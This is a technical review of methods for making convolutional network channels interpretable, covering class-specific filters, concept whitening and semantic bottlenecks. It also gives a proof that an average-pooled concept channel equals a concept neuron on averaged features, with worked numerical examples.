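Here $\Omega$ is the set of all filters in the layer. To get $\mathrm{sim}(A,B)$, one pairs every filter in $A$ with every filter in $B$, takes 1 plus the correlation between their maps, and adds up the results. The loss rewards filters in a group for having similar maps and penalises similarity between groups. It does not prescribe a shape, so a group can come to represent a whole head or a stretch of sky.

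Shen and colleagues scored filters by how consistently their activations fell on the same labelled region. Their filters were more consistent than those of the template method when both covered the same share of the image. Ordinary filters scored little better than maps shuffled between images. On the one-animal task with ResNet-18, accuracy was 97.77% for the ordinary network, 93.30% for the template method and 96.90% for the new method. But on the six-animal task with VGG-16, the new method reached 87.51%, below both the ordinary network and the template method. Some of this loss of accuracy may be avoidable, because *Improving Network Interpretability via Explanation Consistency Evaluation* (2024) reports 7.2% higher accuracy after changing only how much weight each training image received.

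The template method's other weak assumption is that a stable location implies a stable meaning. Filters for "red leg", "black leg" and any leg could all have the same location instability. Location instability therefore doesn't show whether a channel has captured the concept or only the place where the concept usually appears. The measure also fails for flexible bodies. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a snake, whose head and tail don't stay a fixed distance apart, and they call the evaluation of filters an open problem.

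The measure is also lenient, because it uses only the 100 images with the highest activations for each filter and landmark. *LMPNet for Weakly-supervised Keypoint Discovery* (2025) ranked the maps of individual filters by their peak value and found that filters were more selective when they responded more strongly. Even filters that seemed to detect one specific pattern were inconsistent further down the ranking. If the same holds for the interpretable CNN, its filters are less reliable on an average photograph than the published figures suggest.

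### Filters assigned to classes

Another approach gives up parts and ties filters to classes. In Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, the network learns a matrix $G$ with one row per class and one column per filter. Each entry lies between 0 and 1 and acts as a gate. During part of the training, the network multiplies each channel by its gate for the image's true class, which switches off filters assigned to other classes. The full loss is:

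$$\mathrm{CE}(y,\tilde y)+\lambda_1\,\mathrm{CE}(y,\tilde y^{G})+\lambda_2\,d(\lVert G\rVert_1,g)$$

CE is cross-entropy (the usual classification loss), $\tilde y$ is the prediction with all filters on, and $\tilde y^{G}$ is the prediction with the gates applied. The last term penalises $G$ when its entries add up to more than $g$, so most gates close. Every filter keeps at least one fully open gate, and similar classes can share filters. After training, the network runs without gates.

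Liang and colleagues tested this specialisation by deleting the filters assigned to the "plane" class in CIFAR-10. The gated network could no longer recognise planes, but an ordinary network still could after losing the 10% of its filters most active on planes. Gated training reached 91.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 91.7% for ordinary training. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, it reached 67.8%, compared with 69.8% for ordinary training.

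The maps also improved, although no term in this loss refers to position. For cats, the average overlap between a single filter's map and the animal rose from 0.38 to 0.47. This is some evidence that specialisation can sharpen a map without a spatial constraint. But the overlap was measured against the whole animal, and a filter that stops responding to other classes can be expected to stop highlighting the background. The result doesn't show that a filter would locate a part of the animal, such as a leg.

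*PICNN* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the gates with probabilities. A matrix $P$ contains the probability that each filter belongs to each class, and on every pass the network uses these probabilities to decide at random whether to select each filter. It classifies the image once with all the filters and once with only the selected ones. Training minimises the sum of the two classification losses, with a weight of 2 on the second.

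If the true label decides which filters stay on, the network can infer the label from the active filters. Guo and colleagues saw the second loss drop quickly to zero when they allowed this, so they instead select filters using a class drawn from the network's own first prediction. Liang and colleagues' gates depend on the true label, so their gated path seems open to the same shortcut.

With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the filters assigned to a class were enough for 94.8% accuracy, and the remaining filters managed only 33.3%. Overall accuracy barely moved there, but the cost was larger on datasets with more classes:

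| Dataset | Classes | Ordinary | PICNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 95.2% | 95.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 75.5% | 72.4% |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 61.9% | 55.5% |

Zhang and colleagues had predicted a loss of this kind, reasoning that each category gets fewer filters as the number of categories grows. Guo and colleagues also reran the earlier gates on CIFAR-10 and got 83.0% accuracy, far below the ordinary network's 95.2%. That conflicts with the original report of no loss. However, the rerun used a different network and came from a competing group, and the gates lowered accuracy by less than one point on two other datasets, so the 83.0% may partly reflect poor tuning.

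A more direct test of whether filters should serve one class comes from Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*. They measured the selectivity of each filter as:

$$\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the mean activation for the class that activates the filter most, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is the mean for the other classes. They added the average selectivity to the loss, using a weight that could encourage or discourage selectivity, and trained 20 networks at each setting. On TinyImageNet, discouraging selectivity raised the accuracy of ResNet-18 from 51.57% to 53.60%. Encouraging it lowered accuracy at every strength they tried, down to about 25% at the strongest.

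Leavitt and Morcos applied this pressure to every layer except the output, whereas Liang and Guo changed only a late one. But Leavitt and Morcos report similar results when they restricted it to the last three layers. They also found a steep accuracy loss on CIFAR-10, where PICNN had almost none, so the loss seems to depend on how training enforces specialisation as well as on how specialised the filters become.

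Reserving filters for classes is a more basic problem for concept channels, because each of the 112 CUB concepts belongs to at least ten species. A filter reserved for one species can at best represent the red legs of that species, not "red leg" in general, which makes it hard to distinguish from a species detector. The interpretable CNN avoided this on CUB only because its single category was "bird". In general it too assumes that categories don't share parts, and treats a dog's eyes and a cat's eyes as different things. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) presents PICNN as a refinement of the part-based methods. PICNN is more flexible about which filters go with which class, but it isn't designed to find parts.

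### Several filters for one concept

Varshneya, Ledent and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Interpretable Concept Groups in CNNs*, avoid both parts and classes. Before training, they divide the filters of every layer into equal groups, and they want each group to settle on one visual concept of any kind. They turn each filter's map into a soft region $\psi$, with values between 0 and 1 that indicate where the filter is active, and add three terms to the classification loss:

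$$L=L_d+\lambda_{bn}R_{bn}+\lambda_gL_g+\lambda_sL_s$$

$L_d$ is the classification loss. The group activation loss $L_g$ compares the regions of filters in the same group, using a soft version of 1 minus their overlap:

$$\frac{2\lVert\psi_1-\psi_2\rVert_1}{\lVert\psi_1\rVert_1+\lVert\psi_2\rVert_1+\lVert\psi_1-\psi_2\rVert_1}$$

The value is 0 for identical regions and 1 for regions that don't touch. The spatial loss $L_s$ is the average distance of a filter's activity from its own centre, so it favours compact regions, as Zhang's templates do. The block norm $R_{bn}$ adds up the overall size of the weights in each group. It replaces the usual penalty on large weights and encourages the network to rely on a few groups.

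In one test, each artificial image contained two shapes in red, blue or green, and the label recorded only whether a square was present. The 15 possible concepts were three colours, three shapes and their nine combinations. Filters in the second layer of an ordinary network matched 10 of these concepts, compared with 14 when all three terms were used. The labels did not include colour, so this method doesn't share the template method's limitation, at least for the colour of a compact object.

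On photographs, Varshneya and colleagues counted how many different labelled concepts the filters matched. For AlexNet trained on Places365, a dataset of scenes, the count across five layers rose from 130 to 185. With the block norm alone it rose to 173, so most of the gain came from a term that ignores position and does not compare the filters' maps. The count rose much less for AlexNet on ImageNet, from 136 to 141, and for VGG-16 on Places365, from 315 to 332.

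On Places365, AlexNet's accuracy fell from 51.14% to 50.46% and VGG-16's stayed at 54.91%. On ImageNet both networks lost about 1.2 points, although they report a loss of under 1% in each case. VGG-16 fell from 71.79% to 70.55% on ImageNet, while the number of concepts it matched rose only from 259 to 266.

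## Aligning channels with named concepts

A designer who wants a "red leg" channel has to name the concept before training and supply labels for it. Segmentations outline the concept in each picture, so the loss can penalise the channel for high values outside the outline. If the labels are example images, which show only that the concept is present, the loss can penalise high values only in pictures that lack the concept.

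### Channels trained on segmentations

Losch, Fritz and Schiele (2019), in *Interpretability Beyond Classification Output*, used segmentations to build semantic bottleneck networks. Their networks label every pixel of a street scene as one of 19 classes, such as "building" or "car". Because the output is a map, the network does not have to reduce a concept channel to a single score.

The method freezes a trained network, then trains a linear layer to turn the channels at one intermediate layer into 70 concept channels, 59 for parts (a car's wheel, a person's arm) and 11 for materials. The labels come from Broden+, a collection of photographs with outlined parts and materials, and the loss compares the channels with these outlines pixel by pixel. The method then inserts the new layer into the original network and retrains only the layers after it to work from the 70 channels.

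Aligning channels with named concepts lowers accuracy only slightly. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by prediction and label divided by the area they cover together. In *Semantic Bottlenecks*, a follow-up by Losch, Fritz and Schiele (2021), replacing 1,024 channels in the middle of the network with 70 lowered the average IoU from 77.6% to 77.4%. Replacing 4,096 channels near the end instead lowered it to 74.7%.

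To test whether the later layers use the channels as their names suggest, Losch and colleagues set all positive values in the building-related channels to zero. With the bottleneck in the middle of the network, the IoU for buildings fell from 91.4% to 0, while the IoU for cars barely changed. Zeroing a class's channels also lowered the IoU for related classes. For trucks, it fell from 81.1% to 5.6% when the car channels were zeroed, probably because cars and trucks share parts such as wheels. With the bottleneck near the end, buildings kept an IoU of 25.5%, so other channels must have carried some evidence of buildings.

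High accuracy alone would be weaker evidence that the channels represent the concepts they are supposed to. The 2019 experiments also included random concepts unrelated to streets. Small sets of these did worse than relevant concepts, but with 86 concepts the difference was negligible. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) found something similar with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They created 100 meaningless concepts by dividing the space of images with random planes, then trained one model to predict these concepts and another to tell odd digits from even ones using the predictions. The second model was right 92.4% of the time, compared with 78.3% when it used the concepts' true yes-or-no values. Later layers can apparently recover much of what was in the image from enough graded scores, whatever the scores are supposed to mean.

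### An inspectability measure for single channels

Losch and colleagues also proposed a measure of how well channels match concepts, the area under the inspectability curve (AUiC). A threshold turns channel $k$ into a region $M_k$, which they compare with the labelled region $L_c$ for concept $c$:

$$m_{k,c}=\frac12\left(\frac{|M_k\cap L_c|}{|M_k\cup L_c|}+\frac{|\overline{M_k}\cap \overline{L_c}|}{|\overline{M_k}\cup \overline{L_c}|}\right)$$

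The bars stand for everything outside a region, and the pixel counts are totals over all the images. The first term is the ordinary IoU. The second offsets its bias against small concepts, which had led it to match a channel trained on hair to "torso" and "painted". For each channel, they choose the threshold and the concept that give the highest score, $m_k$. They then plot the share of channels that score above a cutoff as the cutoff rises from 0.5 to 1, and double the area under this curve. For $K$ channels, the result is equivalent to:

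$$\mathrm{AUiC}=\frac1K\sum_{k}\max(0,\;2m_k-1)$$

A channel that is never active scores about 0.5 for a small concept, because it is correct almost everywhere outside the concept. It therefore adds nothing to the AUiC. The table gives the two best matches for four channels near the end of the network.

| Channel trained on | Best match | Second match |
|---|---|---|
| Person's hair | person (0.57) | hair (0.55) |
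| Lamp shade | shade (0.58) | lamp (0.53) |
| Person's foot | person (0.53) | foot (0.53) |
| Wood | wood (0.53) | floor (0.52) |

These matches are loose. For something as small as hair, a score of 0.55 corresponds to an ordinary IoU of only about 0.1, and the hair channel matched "person" slightly better than "hair". In a second network, the channel trained on arms matched "torso" best. Training on outlines seems to have aligned these channels with the right object more reliably than with the right part.

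The AUiC is a lenient measure because it credits each channel with its best match, even if that isn't the concept the channel was trained on. On the Broden labels, which cover objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, the concept channels raised the AUiC in late layers from under 0.05 to as much as 0.2. Losch and colleagues used no concept labels and forced a single channel to be active at each position. Their channels reached about 0.6 for matches with the network's own output classes, such as "road", but scored lower than the supervised channels on the Broden labels.

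They also scored how much a match depends on picking the best threshold, where 1 means the choice of threshold doesn't matter. In the middle of the network, ordinary channels averaged 0.077 and concept channels 0.099. The concept maps may therefore look much less distinct to someone who hasn't first found the best threshold.

### Concept whitening

*Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) uses example images because outlining parts pixel by pixel takes a lot of work. Its module replaces a batch normalisation layer, a standard component that rescales each channel separately. The module has two steps, whitening and rotation.

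Let $Z$ be a matrix with one row per channel and one column per cell, counting every cell of every image separately. Whitening subtracts the mean $\mu$ of each channel and then multiplies by a matrix $W$:

$$\psi(Z)=W(Z-\mu\mathbf 1^T),\qquad W^TW=\Sigma^{-1}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each channel varies and how the channels vary together. After whitening, every channel has variance 1 and no two are correlated. Many different matrices $W$ achieve this, because rotating whitened data leaves it white. Chen and colleagues use this freedom to choose an orthogonal matrix $Q$, whose columns $q_1,q_2,\dots$ are the new axes. They look for the one that maximises

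$$\sum_{j} q_j^T\,\overline{\psi}_j\qquad\text{subject to } Q^TQ=I$$

where $\overline{\psi}_j$ is the average whitened feature for the example images of concept $j$. The constraint keeps the axes at right angles and of length 1. The output of the module is $Q^T\psi(Z)$, and its $j$th channel is the concept channel for concept $j$.

For a small example, take a layer with two channels of one cell each. Four pictures produce the values in the second column of the table below. Picture A is the example for "red leg" and picture B is the example for "striped wing". Both channels have a mean of 3, and the matrices are:

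$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}2.5&1.5\\1.5&2.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad W=\begin{pmatrix}0.75&-0.25\\-0.25&0.75\end{pmatrix},\qquad Q=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

| Picture | Original | Centred | Whitened | Rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (red leg) | (5, 5) | (2, 2) | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) |
| B (striped wing) | (2, 4) | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| C | (4, 2) | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (0, −1.41) |
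| D | (1, 1) | (−2, −2) | (−1, −1) | (−1.41, 0) |

Before whitening, concepts A and B point in nearly the same direction from the origin, and A scores higher on both channels. Whitening puts them at right angles, and rotating the axes by 45 degrees then gives each concept its own channel.

In training, Chen and colleagues alternate between two objectives. For 20 batches they train the network to classify images, with $Q$ fixed. They then freeze everything else and update $Q$ on batches of concept images. An ordinary gradient step would skew the axes, so they use an update called the Cayley transform:

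$$Q\leftarrow\left(I+\tfrac{\eta}{2}A\right)^{-1}\left(I-\tfrac{\eta}{2}A\right)Q,\qquad A=GQ^T-QG^T$$

Here $G$ is the gradient and $\eta$ is the step size. This keeps $Q$ orthogonal throughout.

### From a grid to one activation

In a real layer each concept channel is a grid, but aligning it with example images requires one number per image. Chen and colleagues compared four ways of getting that number. The second column of the next table shows the result of applying each to the red-strip map from the first example of a convolution, before the ReLU. The max pooling uses overlapping 2 by 2 windows. The other columns give results from ResNet-18 as AUC, the probability that a picture of the concept gets a higher activation than a picture of something else.

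| Activation | Red-strip map | "Bed", 2nd layer | "Bed", 16th layer | "Person", 16th layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.67 | 0.687 | 0.853 | 0.918 |
| Maximum | 6 | 0.589 | 0.904 | 0.969 |
| Mean of positive values | 4 | 0.614 | 0.924 | 0.968 |
| Mean after max pooling | 2.5 | 0.692 | 0.906 | 0.966 |

In the 16th layer the plain mean does worst, which is a concern for designs that rely on it, such as the Concept-Channels Bottleneck Model. Chen and colleagues explain that an object usually occupies one part of the picture, so averaging over the whole grid dilutes its signal. Colours and textures are more spread out, so the mean works better for early layers. Chen and colleagues chose the mean after max pooling because it did well in both the early layers and the 16th.

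Like the mean, the other three numbers change little or not at all if the high values move to another part of the grid. The alignment step therefore cannot distinguish a "horse" channel that peaks on the horse from one that peaks on the fence behind it. Chen and colleagues reduced this ambiguity by using bounding boxes to crop their example images from larger photographs, which is a limited use of region labels. But a box around an aeroplane still contains sky, and in the second layer, the pictures that most activated the "airplane" channel were of white or grey objects on a blue background.

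The channels did localize their concepts to some extent. Chen and colleagues slid a 32 by 32 patch across the pictures that activated a channel most strongly and recorded where covering the image reduced the activation most. The "horse" channel depended on areas resembling horse legs in the 12th layer and on the horse's body in the 16th. When a picture contained both a book and a person, the channel for each concept depended on its own object. But these are a few illustrated cases with large objects, presented without a count of successes and failures.

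Example images can also define a concept that has no location. In a study of skin lesions, one concept was that the patient was under 20. Chen and colleagues could align a channel with it using photographs of such patients' lesions, but a segmentation could not mark any region of the image as "under 20".

### Tests of purity, separation and accuracy

Chen and colleagues call a concept channel pure if its activation has a high AUC. In their tests on 14 everyday objects, the concept channels were generally purer than both the best single filter in an ordinary network and concept directions fitted to an ordinary network after training.

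Chen and colleagues tested how well the concepts were separated using cosine similarity, which is 1 for features pointing the same way and 0 for features at right angles. They divided the average similarity between pictures of different concepts by the average similarity between pictures of the same concept. The ratio was 0.94 for an ordinary network, 0.35 with concept whitening, and 0.85 when they instead added a loss that trained the first few channels to classify the concepts. They conclude that learning to tell concepts apart isn't enough to separate their representations. That seems fair, but rotation leaves cosine similarities unchanged, so this test gives no evidence that the axes match their named concepts.

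With concept whitening, accuracy on Places365 changed by at most 0.6 points in four networks, falling from 54.5% to 53.9% in ResNet-18 and rising from 55.3% to 55.5% in DenseNet-161. The method needs to sacrifice little accuracy because it names only a few channels and, unlike a bottleneck, lets the classifier use the unnamed ones too. In the skin study, the most important of the 512 channels was unnamed and seemed to respond to the borders of lesions.

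Mahinpei and colleagues showed that a channel can be pure in this sense while other channels also carry information about its concept. They trained a whitened network to decide whether a handwritten digit was less than 4, and aligned two channels with "is 1" and "is 2". The channels passed the purity tests, but the researchers could still predict "is 1", "is 2" and "is 3" from any channel, named or unnamed.

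They give two reasons. First, the purity tests use one number per channel, while the full grid can contain information about other concepts. Second, uncorrelated channels can still depend on each other. For example, if one channel takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often and another contains its square, their correlation is zero, but the first determines the second. In their network, the final classifier received only a pooled value from each channel, so the first reason matters more when whitening is applied earlier in a network. They recommend minimising the mutual information between channels instead of their correlation, at least for concepts that are independent.

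### Concepts that occur together

Many concepts aren't independent. Suppose that, in the small example, "white patch" replaces "striped wing", and both A and B have white patches. The average whitened feature is still (1, 1) for "red leg", but for "white patch" it is now (0, 1). These are 45 degrees apart and the axes have to be 90 degrees apart, so the best rotation is a compromise:

| Picture | Red-leg channel | White-patch channel |
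|---|---|---|
| A (both) | 1.34 | 0.45 |
| B (white patch only) | −0.45 | 1.34 |
| C (neither) | 0.45 | −1.34 |
| D (neither) | −1.34 | −0.45 |

Bird A gets only a third of bird B's score for the white patch, although both have one. The channel has partly shifted to detecting "white patch without a red leg". An AUC test would miss this, because on each channel every picture with the concept still scores higher than every picture without it.

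Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some concepts, such as "airplane" and "sky", are highly correlated in practice. For future work, they suggest sorting concepts into general topics and requiring only the topics to be uncorrelated. The covariance matrix would then be block diagonal, with correlations allowed inside each block.

Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Semantic Tree Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Classification*, responded with a different change. They arrange the concepts in a tree, with "apple" above particular varieties of apple, and add a term to the rotation objective:

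$$\sum_i\left[q_i^T\,\overline{\psi}_i+\frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{c\in\text{children}(i)}q_c^T\,\overline{\psi}_i\right]$$

The sum inside the brackets runs over the $N_i$ children of concept $i$, so pictures of a general concept also activate the channels for the more specific concepts under it. A separate loss keeps the features of sibling concepts apart, but closer to each other than to those of their cousins. Dai and colleagues tested this on 9,173 pictures of fruit, weeds and other farm subjects. Plain whitening gave nearly all the pictures similar scores for two varieties of apple, Melrose and Fuji, while the new method spread the scores out as intended. Accuracy with ResNet-50 stayed between 69.2% and 69.5%, well within the variation between runs.

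This only partly answers the objection. A tree describes concepts that resemble or include each other, whereas an aeroplane and the sky merely appear in the same photographs. Dai and colleagues also still require the axes to be at right angles, which causes the distortion in the small example.

A reviewer raised the same objection in the published peer review of Hou, Xu and Chen (2024), *Concept-Attention Whitening for Interpretable Skin Lesion Diagnosis*, writing that clinical concepts are usually related and that an orthogonal matrix ignores this. Hou and colleagues replied that they wanted an exact one-to-one match between concepts and values in the network, and that they planned to try a "nearly orthogonal matrix". Relaxing the constraint might help with related symptoms, but it would also weaken the separation that whitening is meant to provide.

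### Phrases and generated masks

In the guided concept learning of Wickramanayake and colleagues, each channel stands for a phrase chosen from the 20 most distinctive phrases for each species. The loss that trains a channel to detect its phrase uses only image-level labels. The method doesn't require channels to be uncorrelated.

An extra loss, added to separate "red leg" from "white patch", uses the channel's whole grid of values. It converts the grid into a vector in the same space as a vector for the concept's phrase. The loss is low if the grid is closer to its own phrase than to other phrases, and if the phrase is closer to the grid from a picture with the concept than to the grid from a picture without it. The comparison with a second picture helps only if some birds have the patch without the red leg. Because the loss depends on how the values are arranged, it can influence that arrangement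 even though no label specifies the correct one.

Both losses contribute, and removing the phrase-detection loss cut the share of correct associations from 84.1% to 61.9%. Wickramanayake and colleagues also asked 20 volunteers to rank highlighted regions from four models by how well each region picked out a body part. The guided model had the best average rank, 1.88, compared with 2.74 for the interpretable CNN of Zhang and colleagues. The guided model's filters could still respond to the wrong body part if it looked similar. When the team reused them on new animals, the beak filter responded to a polar bear's muzzle.

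Hou and colleagues try to add location information to concept whitening without drawing outlines. They train a separate classifier on image-level concept labels, then turn its class activation maps into rough masks. When they compute the rotation, they use these masks to pick out the regions relevant to each concept. They tested the method on two skin datasets, with 12 and 22 concepts, and report that their masks worked better than the alternatives they tried.

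One reviewer questioned the accuracy of the masks, since class activation maps tend to cover only the most distinctive part of a target. Hou and colleagues agreed that true masks would be best, but said the datasets had none. Another reviewer noted that the gains over plain concept whitening were small, given that the test used only about 150 images. More fundamentally, the masks depend on a classifier that had no location labels either. If it recognises a concept from the wrong part of the picture, the masks will direct the concept channel to that same part.

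## The objection that average pooling turns a concept channel into a concept neuron

Sceptics of concept channels argue that the training signal matters and the shape of the layer doesn't. A short proof supports this for the simplest kind of concept channel, a 1 by 1 filter followed by global average pooling. This channel gives exactly the same score as a concept neuron attached to averaged features, and training on image-level labels keeps the two identical.

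### Swapping the filter and the average

Let $z_d(p)$ be the value of feature channel $d$ at cell $p$, on a grid with $N$ cells. A 1 by 1 filter with weights $w_d$ and a constant $b$ produces the concept map $A(p)=\sum_d w_d z_d(p)+b$. Its mean is:

$$s=\frac1N\sum_p\Big(\sum_d w_d\,z_d(p)+b\Big)=\sum_d w_d\Big(\frac1N\sum_p z_d(p)\Big)+b$$

The right-hand side is a concept neuron whose inputs are the means of the feature channels. The derivation only changes the order of two sums.

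For example, suppose two features on a grid of four cells have values (2, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0), with weights of 2 and −1. Their weighted sum, the concept map, is (3, −1, 0, 0), which has a mean of 0.5. Averaging each feature first gives 0.5 for both, and the weighted sum is again 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5.

The two versions also learn in the same way, because in both the derivative of the score with respect to $w_d$ is the mean of feature $d$, and its derivative with respect to $z_d(p)$ is $w_d/N$. If they start from the same weights and are trained on the same pictures in the same order, their weights stay the same apart from rounding. With dropout, this holds only if randomly dropping an averaged feature in one version is matched by dropping that feature from every cell in the other.

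*Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (2021) proves the same equality for class scores and concludes that the filter-first design covers every network that averages before applying a linear layer.

### Class activation mapping

Lin and colleagues gave each category its own channel and then averaged each channel. Within a year, *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014), which introduced GoogLeNet, adopted their averaging but added a linear layer after it, so the network no longer had a separate channel for each category.

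Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, showed how to get those channels back. They take the linear layer's weights for a class and apply them to the feature channels before averaging:

$$M_c(p)=\sum_d w_d^c\,z_d(p)$$

This is class activation mapping. The map $M_c$ is what a 1 by 1 filter with the same weights would produce, without the constant. If $c$ is a concept instead of a class, $M_c$ is a concept map. A model that averages its features before its concept neurons therefore has a map for every concept, even if nobody has displayed it.

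Zhou and colleagues came close to doing this for concepts. They trained a linear classifier on averaged features to distinguish images whose captions contained a short phrase from random images, then mapped its weights back onto the grid. They showed two examples in which the maps highlight relevant regions, but didn't score the maps. On the CUB bird dataset, they trained a linear classifier on averaged features to recognise the species, then drew a box around the high values in each map. The box had an intersection over union of at least 0.5 with the true box in 41.0% of images, compared with 5.5% by chance. So linear units on averaged features can give useful maps without location labels, at least for whole birds.

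Wickramanayake and colleagues did not compare their guided concept learning with a concept-neuron baseline. If nothing nonlinear came between their 1 by 1 filters and the average, the equality also implies that a baseline trained without the loss on the grid would have produced the same maps and the same 78.8% of correct associations.

### Why Grad-CAM gives the same map

For a concept neuron on averaged features, the gradients that Grad-CAM averages are the same at every cell of a channel. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) explains that backpropagation divides the weight equally among the cells that went into the average. Grad-CAM at the last feature layer therefore gives:

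$$\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_d\frac{w_d}{N}z_d(p)\Big)=\frac1N\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(A(p)-b\big)$$

This is the positive part of the concept map without its constant. Selvaraju and colleagues proved more generally that their weights match those of class activation mapping up to a constant factor. Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026) derive the version above in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* for a concept bottleneck model with 1 by 1 filters.

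The constant $b$ can change what a viewer sees. If $b$ is −3 and the features at a cell contribute 2, the full concept map is negative there, but Grad-CAM highlights the cell. Grad-CAM can't serve as an independent check on a linear concept map, because it is the same calculation apart from the constant. It also can't show an advantage for the channel layout, since it gives the same picture for the equivalent concept neuron.

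### A 3 by 3 filter adds little to the score

Klein and colleagues used 3 by 3 filters in their Concept-Channels Bottleneck Model, so the simple proof doesn't quite cover it. If the filter moves one cell at a time, the grid is padded with zeros to keep the map the same size, and the network averages the map without a nonlinearity, then each of the filter's nine weights multiplies a shifted copy of the feature grid. Averaging adds up nearly the same cells for every weight, so the score depends mainly on the sum of the nine weights.

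The exceptions are at the border. On an 8 by 8 grid, the centre tap reads all 64 cells. The taps above, below, left and right of it each miss one row or column, or 8 cells. The corner taps miss a row and a column, or 15 cells. If $m(u,v)$ is the set of cells that tap $(u,v)$ misses, the score is:

$$s=b+\sum_d\Big(\sum_{u,v}w_d(u,v)\Big)\bar z_d-\frac1{64}\sum_d\sum_{u,v}w_d(u,v)\sum_{p\in m(u,v)}z_d(p)$$

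Here $\bar z_d$ is the mean of feature $d$. The first two terms are a concept neuron on averaged features, with one summed weight per feature, and the last term is the border correction. If all nine weights for a feature are equal, a cell on the edge of the grid counts two-thirds as much as one in the interior, and a corner cell counts four-ninths as much. The score therefore depends somewhat on position, but only on distance from the edge of the photograph. Without the border of zeros, the map would shrink to 6 by 6 and the correction would be larger, because each tap would cover only 36 of the 64 cells.

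Averaging can erase a detection, as the vertical-strip filter from the first worked example shows. Each row of the filter is −1, 2, −1, which adds up to zero. With a border of zeros, the mean of its map before the ReLU is therefore exactly zero for any picture whose left and right columns are blank. A thin strip in the middle still gives strong values in the map, but the positive and negative values cancel in the average.

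With 2,048 features and 112 concepts, 1 by 1 filters have 229,376 weights and 3 by 3 filters have 2,064,384, excluding biases. Without a nonlinearity, the additional 1.8 million weights can change the score only through the border of the feature map, so they don't add much capacity. This fits poorly with Klein and colleagues' capacity hypothesis.

The extra weights make the map less reliable. If all of a filter's weight moves from the centre tap to the right-hand tap, the score stays the same apart from the border correction, but every peak in the map moves by one cell. In Inception-v3, one cell is 32 pixels of the photograph, which can move a peak from a bird's leg to its belly. Training with an image-level loss does almost nothing to favour one position over the other.

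Training would probably blur the map instead of shifting it. The gradients for the nine taps differ only through the border, so each step changes the taps by almost the same amount. The trained filter would be roughly a uniform block plus what remains of its random starting weights. For the same reason, the summed weight moves about eight times as far per step as the single weight of a 1 by 1 filter at the same learning rate. This might explain why Klein and colleagues saw slightly faster convergence, since they copied the baseline's learning rate.

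### Does the standard bird model average first?

All of this counts against the channel model only if its baseline averages before the concept layer, which Koh and colleagues don't explicitly say. For the x-rays, they say that a ResNet-18 extracts features and a single fully connected layer predicts the concepts from them.

The usual form of Inception-v3 does average before its final linear layer. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) lists an 8 by 8 pooling step after the final grid, then a linear layer on the 2,048 resulting numbers. PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.inception* has the same sequence, with dropout between the pooling and the linear layer. Both match Huang and colleagues' description of the bird model.

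So if Koh and colleagues, and later Klein and colleagues, kept the standard ending and changed only its number of outputs, the concept neurons in the baseline already had concept maps. If Klein and colleagues also put no nonlinearity between their filters and the average, their model computes almost the same family of scores as that baseline. They don't mention an activation function there or say how they treated the border. This conclusion is derived, and nobody has published an experiment that tests it on their model. If it holds, comparing the two designs with the same training and the same way of making maps would show little difference in where in the image their evidence lies.

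### Different maps with the same score

Average pooling can also give different maps in a single concept channel the same score. For example, the four-cell maps [4, 0, 0, 0] and [1, 1, 1, 1] both have a mean of 1, although the first has a sharp peak and the second is flat. If the label is "present" and the model uses the usual logistic loss, both maps give a probability of 0.73 and a loss of 0.31.

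Their gradients match too. *Object-Extent Pooling for Weakly Supervised Single-Shot Localization* (2017) points out that average pooling sends the same gradient to every location in the map. Here, training pushes all four cells up equally, whether or not they lie over the leg, so the loss can't favour the sharp map or correct the flat one.

Yet such maps often do peak on the right object, because the same filter weights apply at every cell of every image. If a feature appears on red legs and nowhere else, it will tend to be present in images labeled "red leg" and absent from others, so training gives it a high weight and the map peaks at the leg. Where red legs usually come with a white patch, as in Wickramanayake and colleagues' data, the map can peak at the patch instead. Localization therefore depends on the features and on which things occur together in the data, and the same is true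 for a concept neuron on averaged features.

### What breaks the equality

Some design changes do make a concept channel different from a concept neuron, but not all of them help with location. The next table compares three maps for a bird whose leg is in the first cell. The last column uses Yan and colleagues' loss, which trains a map to be positive inside a labelled region and negative outside it. It sets $b$ to zero and uses their published settings.

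| Map | Mean | Maximum | Mean of the top two | Loss on the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [4, 0, 0, 0] | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0.35 |
| [1, 1, 1, 1] | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.51 |
| [0, 4, 0, 0] | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3.91 |

Max pooling replaces the mean with the highest value. It can tell a peak from a flat map, but it gives the same score when the peak is in the wrong place. It also sends the gradient to a single cell. Zhou and colleagues argue that averaging encourages a network to find the whole extent of an object, while max pooling requires only one distinctive part. Their ImageNet results fit this, though the difference is small: GoogLeNet had a top-5 localization error of 43.0% with averaging and 45.3% with max pooling. *Object-Extent Pooling* predicts that an averaged map will cover the full object plus nearby or correlated background. Such broad coverage is tolerable for a whole bird but harmful for a leg,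 so the ImageNet result may not carry over to small concepts.

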